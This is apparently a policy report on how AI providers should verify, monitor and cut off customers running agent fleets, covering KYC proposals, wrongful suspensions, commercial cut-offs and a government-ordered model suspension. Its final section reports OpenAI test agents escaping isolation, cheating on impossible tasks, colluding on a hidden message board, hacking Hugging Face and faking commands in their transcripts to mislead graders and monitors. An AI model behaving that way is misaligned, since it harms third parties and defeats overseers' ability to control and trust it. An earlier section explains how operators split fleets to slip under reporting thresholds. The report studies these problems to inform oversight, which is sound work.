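- Verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controls a corporate customer or owns at least 25% of it.
- Require foreign resellers to run similar checks, and drop those that don't within 30 days of receiving evidence of the failure.
- Keep the identity records for two years after a customer last uses or closes the account.
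- Tell the department when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

Companies that broke the rule could face civil or criminal penalties. Companies would also need a procedure for legitimate customers who fail verification or whose identity a fraudster has used. OpenAI's current policy does not let staff override a failed check, so it might not meet that requirement.

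Most sales of access to a model would probably fall outside the definition. A retailer that sends requests to Claude, for example, cannot install its own software on Anthropic's machines. If a foreign retailer rented an American server to run its scaffolding, the server company would have to identify the retailer but might not know that the server controls 200 agents. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers a provider that hosts the agents and lets them run any program.

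Industry and think tanks objected. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but considered the proposed methods ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about privacy and security. Some commenters on an earlier version thought skilled attackers would get around the identity checks.

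The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but the proposal was not binding. It rested on executive orders that President Trump signed in 2021 and President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis, including the instructions to require the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers.

Two other American measures touch on the subject, but neither clearly requires a model provider to find out who launched 1,000 agents through its API. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications but has exceptions that generally allow AI providers to monitor for misuse. The exceptions don't require them to do so. A House bill from June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents, according to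 PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but this concerns their models, not their customers.

### Reasons for a mandate

Voluntary checks put careful providers at a disadvantage. If one provider takes two days to examine a company's documents and another needs only a credit card, criminals will choose the second, and so will honest operators in a hurry. Zhipu's employees similarly left Anthropic's Fable model for others whose safeguards they judged weaker. A legal duty would remove this disadvantage among the providers it covers, if regulators enforced it. The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act shows that an unenforced duty achieves little.

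Identity records also help investigators after an attack. The Commerce proposal describes foreign hackers who rent servers briefly and move to new ones before authorities can trace them, sometimes through resellers who keep no customer records. Records kept for two years would let police get a name long after the account had closed. That name might belong to someone whose API key the attackers had stolen, or who had sold the use of a passport for $20. It would then be less useful, though someone who sold a passport may be able to identify the buyer.

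Operators can also spread a campaign over several providers. American banks have legal ways to deal with a similar problem. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. They mentioned this sharing in about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total.

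Investigators can also use FinCEN to send financial institutions the names of suspects and ask whether those suspects have accounts or transactions there. In the same year, they asked about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. A similar system for AI could have helped with the distillation networks without requiring reports on customers nobody suspected.

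Providers need some legal protection to share information this way, because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Congress could permit all of this without requiring identity checks, so the need for information sharing supports a law allowing it more strongly than it supports a KYC mandate.

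### The Cato Institute's objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against broad know-your-customer requirements for AI. In its hypothetical example, Company X wants to buy access from Lab Y, and the law requires labs to track customers who do cybersecurity work. Lab Y asks how many accounts the company wants, what percentage of them will do such work, and what the work involves. It will also keep the company's logs for at least 30 days. Cato lists eight premises behind such a mandate.

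1. **People are generally free to do business, and the parties decide what records to keep.** Cato accepts this as the starting point.
2. **Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.** Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky security work from the routine kind. It expects them to cover both, and some innovators to leave the field to avoid the scrutiny.
3. **Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate.** Cato wants the government to test heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices first.
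4. **Reducing the risk requires knowing more about customers.** Cato answers that banks collect a great deal of information with little to show for it.
5. **Providers can identify the risky transactions precisely.** Someone testing a rural hospital system's defences and a member of a ransomware gang might both ask for a map of a network's exposed services. Cato expects honest firms to explain themselves truthfully and criminals to lie, so that the checks "filter for candor, more so than criminality".
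6. **Providers will not collect unnecessary information, or will not misuse it.** Company X's answers might reveal its product plans or its clients' unpatched flaws. Thousands of such records together would give a thief a list of targets.
7. **Detection will lead to enforcement.** An American subpoena carries little weight in many countries, and the agencies lack money and staff.
8. **Enforcement will serve the public.** Cato fears that agencies will avoid difficult cases and go after startups, which would protect the big AI companies from competition.

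The hospital example seems to me to support asking questions, since nothing in the request itself separates the two users.

Cato is right that relying only on what customers say about themselves favours good liars, but a provider can check a claimed permission with the organisation said to have given it. The provider can ask the hospital whether it hired the tester, and the same check would expose the gang if it made that claim.

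Heavier penalties are also a weak alternative, because courts can punish only people whom investigators have identified. Better security practice is a viable alternative, and it works whichever model the attacker uses. Cato's demand for tests is also fair, and a government could meet it by trying a narrow know-your-customer duty before a broad one.

The objection about stored records depends on what a provider has to store. Anthropic already keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days by default, so Company X's position is close to what some customers accept now. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep records for five years, and five years of prompts would be much more useful to a thief than 30 days of them. The Commerce proposal required long-term records only of how the company had checked the customer's identity. A thief who stole those would learn who the customers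 were but not which flaws they had found. Answers about purpose would reveal more than identity records but less than prompts, and a provider could delete them once it had checked them.

Cato also warns that many security researchers, academics and journalists will stop asking models how attacks work, or move to foreign and open-weight models that no American provider can monitor, if they know that a provider catalogues their questions for possible government review. They ask these questions so that they can defend against attacks or write about them. Cato offers no measurement of this effect, but the worry is reasonable. A duty triggered by anything "cyber-related" would cover a journalist with one question about ransomware. Limiting the duty to people who direct agents at other organisations' networks would avoid that.

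Its point about foreign criminals is weaker, because a provider that knows an account belongs to a banned group can close it even if no court will ever try the members. The worry about startups is more serious, because a small provider has to build much the same checking system as a large one with fewer customers to pay for it.

Cato concedes only that a lab should know exactly who its partners are when it gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. These partners are few enough for the lab to examine each one properly, and they have asked for something unusual. Much of that also applies to OpenAI's vetted programme for security work, although Cato does not extend the concession that far.

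### The 275 investigations

Cato supports its fourth objection with three figures for a single year of the Bank Secrecy Act: $59 billion in compliance costs, 28 million reports on customers, and 275 IRS investigations. Cato's own analyst Nicholas Anthony took these figures from sources of very different quality in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026).

FinCEN's totals for the 2025 fiscal year add up to about 28.7 million reports, including 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. About 1.8 million of the rest are forms on which people declare their own foreign accounts, so not all of the 28.7 million are reports by banks on their customers.

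The $59 billion is an estimate of financial crime compliance costs from a 2023 study by the data company LexisNexis. Egan and Heim cite a LexisNexis estimate of $40.7 billion for 2022, so either costs rose by 45% in about a year or these estimates are fairly imprecise. Cato Institute (2026) compared the same $59 billion with the previous year's 27.5 million reports and 370 investigations. Identity checks account for only part of the cost, averaging 29% of the cost of complying with the Act at 11 banks examined by the GAO, the congressional audit office.

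The 275 is Anthony's own estimate. FinCEN published percentages but not the number of IRS criminal investigations, so he averaged earlier years and assumed 2,631. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of investigations began with a report under the Act, which would make about 308. Of those, 89.3%, or about 275, began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony seems to have left out the cases that began with other reports, but including them would only raise the estimate to 308, which does little to strengthen the case for the system.

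A more important limitation is that the figure covers only one agency, while FinCEN says 464 can search the reports. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports in the same year, but FinCEN doesn't say how many of the investigations behind those arrests began with a report. No one knows how many criminals the system deterred, either. Dividing $59 billion by 275 gives about $215 million per investigation, but that isn't a real cost per investigation because it leaves out these other possible benefits.

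The IRS (2026) says its investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, and that almost 89% of investigations had a report linked to the main subject. Its criminal investigation chief, Guy Ficco, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". His description is hard to reconcile with the 11.7% figure. Anthony replies that if the reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone, the government could get the same records with a warrant. This is his best argument, and it applies directly to AI, because a law could require providers to verify identities and keep the records without sending the government anything until a judge approved it.

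Anthony also repeats a story from a former FinCEN director, who learned that the FBI valued the data as a source of verified names and addresses, which Anthony compares to a phone book. But investigators lack exactly that information when a campaign is run through 24,000 false accounts.

By FinCEN's percentages, suspicious activity reports led to nearly ten times as many IRS investigations as currency transaction reports did, although banks filed fewer than a quarter as many. Each suspicious activity report was therefore about 43 times as likely to start an investigation, a comparison Cato does not make. This ratio doesn't depend on Anthony's estimate, because the total number of investigations cancels out. Currency transaction reports have other uses, such as helping to prove structuring, but reports based on a transaction's size were far worse at finding unknown criminals than reports based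 on suspicious conduct.

### A threshold of 1,000 agents

Suppose a law required providers to identify and report anyone who ran more than 1,000 agents at once. An operator wants to use 2,000 agents to break into company networks, and opens two accounts at each of two providers, with 500 agents on each account.

- **If the law counts each account separately**, all four accounts are at half the limit and nobody reports anything.
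- **If each provider has to add up a customer's accounts**, it first has to discover that its two accounts have the same operator. Even then it counts exactly 1,000 agents, which is not more than 1,000.
- **If the providers have to combine their counts**, they reach 2,000 and the law applies. For this they need to share information about customers whom neither has any reason to suspect.

Four borrowed identities, at the invented price of $20 each, would cost the operator $80 and defeat the second and third versions, unless the providers linked the accounts by other means. Splitting a fleet is easier than structuring cash because it takes a small change to the software rather than repeated trips to the bank.

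The operator could also stay within the limit by using fewer agents. Based on Toby Ord's estimates of how much extra agents help, an attack would take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long with 1,000 agents as with 2,000, but it would cost less because it would use 19 to 29% fewer agent-hours.

An honest insurer might normally run 300 agents, but run 1,200 for three days at the end of each quarter to check invoices against payments, which puts it over the threshold. Since it has nothing to hide, it runs them all on one account under its own name. If one large fleet in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier invented example, providers would report 9,999 operators like this insurer for each malicious one. Once the malicious operator splits its fleet, providers would report only honest operators.

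Congress could make it a crime to split a fleet between providers to avoid the limit, as it did with splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting rules. But companies have ordinary reasons to use two providers, such as price or the risk of an outage, so prosecutors would have to prove why an operator had split its fleet. Providers would also struggle to count agents. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which API requests come from the same agent. Requests or spending would be easier to measure, but operators could still split them between providers, and a limit would still affect honest firms with heavy use.

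### Capability and conduct as triggers

A law could instead require operators to identify themselves before getting a particularly dangerous capability, such as a model that refuses fewer hacking requests. This fits Cato's concession and would affect far fewer people than a size limit. For example, it would not apply to an insurer checking invoices. The provider would also know who the customer was before any harm occurred.

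A duty limited to a list of dangerous capabilities would miss many cases. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary Claude accounts and mostly free, standard tools. The distillation networks collected ordinary answers, and the French advertising agency needed only a model that could write articles. Someone who stole a verified customer's key would also get that customer's access. The list would need regular revision, because a skill that only one restricted model has this year may be common in cheaper models next year. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of their computing threshold for a similar reason.

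The duty could instead depend on conduct. A provider would have to identify an operator, and perhaps report it, after seeing agents test stolen passwords, move through the networks of unrelated organisations, or work from dozens of accounts that share a payment card. The banking figures support this approach. The duty would apply to a fleet of 20 agents as well as one of 20,000, and splitting a fleet into linked accounts would be a reason for suspicion.

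However, a provider can only see conduct once the agents have started, and in some of Anthropic's cases the agents took over systems or copied data within hours. If an operator scans with one provider's model and steals data with another's, neither provider may ever see enough to trigger the duty. Under zero data retention, a provider could not see sequences of activity that unfold over days. The provider would also have to monitor every customer to find the few who trigger the duty, which raises the privacy objections that a check at sign-up avoids.

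Penalties could make over-reporting worse. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and Cato predicts that AI companies facing fines for a missed criminal would report every borderline customer. Penetration testers would be affected first, since their work looks most like an attack. A law could reduce the pressure to over-report by punishing only providers that knowingly ignored listed warning signs, and by letting providers question customers before reporting them. A tester could then quickly clear up the matter by showing a signed contract, without being reported to the government.

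## Cut-offs that were mistaken or commercial

Providers can question a customer before suspending its accounts, but they don't always do so. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial services company. It restored them about 15 hours later and apologised. Providers also cut customers off, or raise their prices sharply, for reasons that have little to do with abuse. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models from everyone.

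### Belo's fifteen hours

Belo's staff learned of the suspension on April 18 from an email saying that Anthropic had picked up "a high volume of signals" that broke its usage policy. Anthropic didn't say which signals or which part of the policy. Mint reported that Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, wrote on X that he had no idea what Belo had done wrong.

More than 60 people lost their conversation histories, Claude's connections to Belo's other software, and their "skills" (saved instructions for particular jobs). Having access to Google's Gemini as well gave Belo only partial protection, since switching, Molina said, would mean giving up the histories and the processes built around Claude.

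The only way to appeal was to fill in a Google Form. Molina complained in public. When Anthropic restored the accounts, it said it had investigated the appeal, and Molina concluded that the suspension was apparently a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether the appeal or the bad publicity got the accounts back. Other users claimed they had been submitting the same form for months without success.

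Anthropic has not explained the mistake. A classifier could have flagged employees' questions about stolen cards and money laundering, which are presumably common at a payments company. Sixty accounts that share an employer may also share a payment card and an internet address, which are signs that Anthropic uses to find networks of false accounts. Or perhaps one employee misused an account, in which case Anthropic could have suspended only that account.

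Belo was probably not alone. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous post on a technology forum under the name alpinisme, describes about 70 employees of an agricultural technology company waking up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally, so the writer, who worked there, thought they had done something wrong until they learned on Slack that everyone had received one. The company's administrators had received no warning either. Nobody has verified this story, but other providers have admitted similar mistakes. OpenAI once posted a notice that a fault had incorrectly suspended some accounts, and a reply on Google's developer forum promised a "system-wide automated unban" after suspensions from its Antigravity coding tool.

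Anthropic's help pages now describe a slightly better process. Members of a suspended organisation can press a button to request a review, and banned users can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. Anthropic also says it warns API customers when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds. But according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, Anthropic's usage policy does not guarantee customers a warning, a chance to fix the problem or an appeal before they lose access.

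### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and *Platform Security* (2025) with figures for late 2025 that No AI Lockout, a campaign for fairer appeals, copied from Anthropic's site.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
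| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or its reviewers became more willing to admit them.

Anthropic has reversed fewer than 0.4% of its bans, while 10.6% of appeals succeed. The share of bans that are mistaken probably lies between these two figures. The appeal success rate is probably too high an estimate, because innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones. The reversal rate is probably too low, because some innocent people never appeal and others lose. It also falls whenever Anthropic bans a reseller with thousands of false accounts, since the reseller is unlikely to appeal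 thousands of times.

Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans are mistakes by having experienced reviewers examine 1,000 banned accounts chosen at random. If the true rate were about 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about one and a half percentage points, assuming the reviewers were right. Anthropic could also publish how long appeals take and how many bans affect whole organisations. A company like Belo could judge its risk much better from those figures than from the total number of bans.

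Reviewing every appeal properly seems affordable. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes (an invented figure), 46 people working eight hours a day could handle them all. Complicated cases would take longer, but the staff would still be small for a company that serves much of the software industry.

### A hundred abusers in a million

The classifier in the earlier invented example wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate fleets, and a provider might hope to solve the problem with a better one. Suppose that it has 1,000,000 operators and 100 of them are abusers. Its test catches 99% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

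The test flags 99 abusers. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 legitimate operators, or about 1,000. If a provider suspended every flagged operator, about 91% of the suspensions would be mistaken. For half of them to be correct, the provider would need to cut false alarms by nine-tenths, to one in 10,000 legitimate operators.

The same test's flags are much more reliable where abuse is more common. If 10,000 of the million operators were abusers, the test would flag 9,900 of them and 990 legitimate operators, so about 91% of the flags would be correct. A provider might therefore suspend new accounts that use stolen credit cards almost automatically, but it should be far more careful with a company that has paid its bills for two years.

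A second check helps if it uses different information from the first. Suppose an employee looks up each flagged company's public records and calls its office, and this confirms 90% of the abusers but also wrongly confirms 5% of the legitimate operators. The provider then suspends 89 abusers and 50 legitimate operators, so 64% of the suspensions are now correct. The second check spares 950 legitimate operators but also lets ten abusers go.

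If the second check is another model reading the same conversations, it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, such as flagging a payments company's questions about stolen cards. If the second model confirmed half of the false alarms, 500 legitimate operators would still lose their accounts.

### Slow, ask, restrict, suspend

A provider can start with a response milder than suspension and become stricter as it learns more. With the same 1,099 flagged operators and more invented numbers, this might go as follows.

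1. **Slow.** The provider cuts every flagged fleet to a tenth of its normal speed. Three hours of work now takes 30.
2. **Ask.** It tells each operator what kind of activity caused concern and asks for an explanation. Of the legitimate operators, 900 give a good answer and get their speed back. So do 20 abusers who lie well.
3. **Restrict.** The provider blocks risky actions by the remaining 179, such as logging in to other organisations' systems, and lets their other work continue. An employee then reviews each account and clears 90 legitimate operators and four abusers.
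4. **Suspend.** The provider suspends whoever is left.

| Response | Legitimate operators affected | Abusers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 99 |
| Restrict | 100 | 79 |
| Suspend | 10 | 75 |

Ten innocent operators lose their accounts instead of 1,000, but 24 abusers whom an immediate suspension would have stopped keep their access, and the other 75 lose it later than they would have. That is a good trade if the abusers are writing spam, but it may be a terrible one if they are stealing medical records. A provider that sees agents copying a database out of somebody else's network should therefore block the copying before questioning the operator. Even then, it can often block one action without stopping the whole fleet.

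Slowing a fleet down also does little against an operator who directs each step by hand, because the attack already runs slower than the agents could. And it can hurt an honest operator with a deadline nearly as much as a suspension would, so the provider has to read the operator's answers quickly if this first step is to be milder than a suspension.

Anthropic already has parts of this system, including its warnings to API customers and the identity checks that let some flagged users keep their accounts. Belo's suspension suggests that Anthropic doesn't always use them in the right order. Emailing Molina first to ask about the signals, whatever they were, would have taken almost no effort.

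Restrictions also have to be visible. Anthropic limited its Fable 5 model to hinder people developing competing language models, and at first it didn't show users when the limits applied. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened, and nobody can appeal against a restriction they don't know about. After criticism, the company made the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers.

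### Cursor's new owner

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several providers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* objected to Cursor's new owner and did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after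 a change of control, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, about 11 weeks.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Programmers could have kept using them in Cursor with their own API keys, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that these keys would not have worked for cloud agents, background agents or automations. Anyone running a fleet through Cursor would therefore have had to rebuild it, while people who only chatted with one model would hardly have noticed the change.

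OpenAI had a believable security reason, since it had already caught a company in the same group breaking its terms, but it also had an obvious commercial one. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by a market research firm, argued that the decision made access to models a "competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and OpenAI's own executives might find it hard to tell too.

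OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On November 12, it extended Cursor's access without a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On December 2, it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then called Grok Build, and added Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

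If those protections are real, OpenAI could perhaps have asked for them in August and spared its customers three months of uncertainty, though SpaceX might not have agreed without the threat of a cut-off. Neither company has published the terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses from TechCrunch about money, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and notes that nothing confirms them.

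### OpenClaw and the price of a subscription

OpenClaw is a free program for running your own agents on a provider's model. Many of its users had a Claude subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting them use that subscription with OpenClaw. They could still connect it to Claude, but they had to pay separately for what they used, which raised some people's costs to as much as 50 times what they had been, according to The Next Web (2026).

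The Decoder (2026) attributed this to the conflict between flat prices and agents, which keep working long after a person chatting with Claude would stop. A few enthusiasts can therefore use far more than their fees cover. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee. OpenClaw's creator, who was not a neutral observer because he had joined OpenAI two months earlier, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

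Anthropic was entitled to charge heavy users more, and raising prices while offering an alternative is much milder than a ban. But a company with 10,000 agents was probably already paying API prices, so the change fell mainly on hobbyists and very small businesses. It also did nothing to distinguish useful fleets from harmful ones, since a criminal with a stolen API key doesn't pay for the tokens.

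Anthropic dropped the policy within three months. In May, it announced a separate allowance of credits for outside agents, which VentureBeat (2026) called a major reversal. In June it paused that plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that, for the time being, use through outside apps would still count towards the ordinary subscription limits. Anyone who had rebuilt their agents for another provider in April had done so because of a rule that no longer applied.

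### The suspension of June 2026

In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reported in October in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Every operator using those models lost access, whatever it had been doing with them. The suspension lasted roughly 30 times as long as Belo's, and no customer could have ended it by appealing, because none had done anything wrong.

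Such an order makes sense if the danger lies in the model itself. If a model can help thousands of people attack hospitals, checking customers one at a time may be too slow. But the order is the least selective measure available, and it takes the model away from people who use it for defence too. Operators could move to an older Claude model or another provider, though a fleet that relied on the stronger model might then do the same work badly.

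Anthropic has since tried to make this sort of order harder to obtain. It proposed a bill under which the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could impose a suspension. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing bill in the House.

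Involving a judge would be better than letting officials decide alone. But the hearing would be about the model, so an operator with a clean record would still lose access to it along with everyone else.

### Losing a means of work

The main objection to cut-offs on grounds of freedom is that a handful of companies control the strongest models, more and more people need those models to do their jobs, and the companies can take them away overnight without giving reasons or a hearing. A taxi driver who loses a city licence can usually demand both, but a programmer whose provider closes an account has only what the contract offers, which may be just a form to fill in.

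In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people from the government, not from private companies, but the courts' reasoning is still useful. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court said that judges should weigh how much a person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and what the procedure would cost. The Court decided that a hearing after the man in that case lost his disability benefits was enough. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, it had required a hearing before officials stopped someone's welfare payments, because that person might have nothing else to live on.

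By that standard, Belo should have had a warning. It lost a great deal, mistakes are common when abuse is rare, and asking would have taken little effort. The owner of a three-day-old account that is testing stolen passwords has a much weaker claim to advance notice, because the delay would harm the victims, but should still be able to appeal later.

Providers reply that they are businesses and can choose their customers. A company required to serve everyone would have had to keep answering the networks that were copying its model. Customers who dislike a provider's decisions can leave, as Molina threatened to do by switching to Codex, and a provider that keeps suspending honest companies will lose them.

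This is a good answer for large customers with choices. Cursor's users had models from Anthropic and Google, and SpaceX could negotiate. It is a much weaker answer for a freelancer, because no provider would notice if they left.

### Reasons, appeals and notice

Giving reasons is the easiest remedy. Providers are right to worry that a detailed explanation would teach criminals what to change. But "we suspect that you are reselling access" or "an account in your organisation appeared to be testing stolen cards on Tuesday" reveals very little, and would have let Belo answer. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services that host users' content to explain why they have suspended someone. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude's consumer service, so the law may not help an operator who runs a fleet through the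 API.

An appeal helps only if somebody reads it soon. No AI Lockout asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back" for people who can't attract attention on social media. A provider could promise that a person would review any business's suspension within four hours, and that the account would be restored in restricted form if nobody did. Criminals would appeal too, so the restrictions would have to stay in place until the review was finished.

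Notice periods suit commercial decisions well. If a provider dislikes a customer's new owner or wants to charge more, nobody gets hurt while the customer spends two months moving. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that cloud customers in the EU can leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data within 30 days, but have no matching protection if the provider ends the service. It is also unclear whether these rules cover access to a model.

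A law could require 60 days' notice for commercial cut-offs and none for suspected abuse. Providers would then be tempted to label commercial cut-offs as suspected abuse, and the Cursor case shows how easily a company can have both reasons at once. To discourage this, the law could let the customer ask an independent arbitrator to review the evidence afterwards, and make the provider pay for the lost notice if it had no evidence of abuse.

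### Common carriers and the right to compute

Some people would go further and treat AI providers as common carriers, an old legal category for businesses such as railways and telephone companies, which must serve anyone who pays, on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination. OpenAI's opinion of Elon Musk would then not have been a good enough reason to drop Cursor. The rule would have helped OpenClaw's users less, since carriers can charge more to people who use more. It would have helped Belo least, because carriers can disconnect customers they believe are breaking the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

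AI providers also differ from phone companies in that a provider's model can write a fraudster's script and talk to the victim, while a phone company only carries the call. Phone companies generally aren't responsible for what their customers say, and if the law gave AI providers the same protection, they would have much less reason to look for malicious fleets. If the law made them serve everyone and also held them responsible for the results, they would have to accept customers they were afraid of. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that let a provider refuse a customer for many reasons, but not simply because the customer or its owner sells a competing product.

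Montana's "right to compute" law, passed in 2025, allows the state to restrict people's lawful use of computing only where this is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The law limits the government, so neither Belo nor Cursor could have used it against a provider. The June suspension is closer to what such laws are for, but it was ordered by the federal government, which a state cannot overrule. Congress would have to pass a similar right itself and decide whether operators as well as developers could sue to enforce it.

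## OpenAI's own agents and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in this case, whereas providers in the earlier cases had to decide what to do about somebody else's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of its own agents to measure how well its models could hack. About 700 of them got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

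The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous system of agents was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced the link on July 21. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and accessed some internal data.

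### A fleet that became a swarm

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Nearly all the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

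Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. When agents couldn't finish a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and came across each other while doing so.

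One agent became an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others found agents that were about to run out of budget and recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. When some agents found a way into Hugging Face, others quickly dropped what they were doing. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

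The attack was also unnecessary, because within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed check worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal. Their motive makes little difference to Hugging Face, but a monitor designed only to catch agents copying answers might miss an attack by agents that already have them.

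METR's inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and agreed with METR on seven questions that left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied. It also says it took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work.

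Some of the records were unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run a different command. The cases METR found were only small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR finding altered output in the transcripts it received, unless the transcripts and the logs are different records. A provider that wants to monitor capable agents has to keep its records somewhere the agents can't reach.

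### A truthful answer about purpose

If somebody had asked OpenAI on July 7 what these agents were for, it would have said that it was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment. An identity check would have confirmed that the operator was OpenAI. Questions about purpose can at least force a criminal to tell a lie that a provider might later expose, but OpenAI's answer would have been true.

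The agents' instructions wouldn't have helped much either. The instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and included a warning that other methods would fail. OpenAI's description of the job no longer matched what the agents were doing once they reached the message board. There they also began receiving assignments from each other, and may have treated these as instructions.

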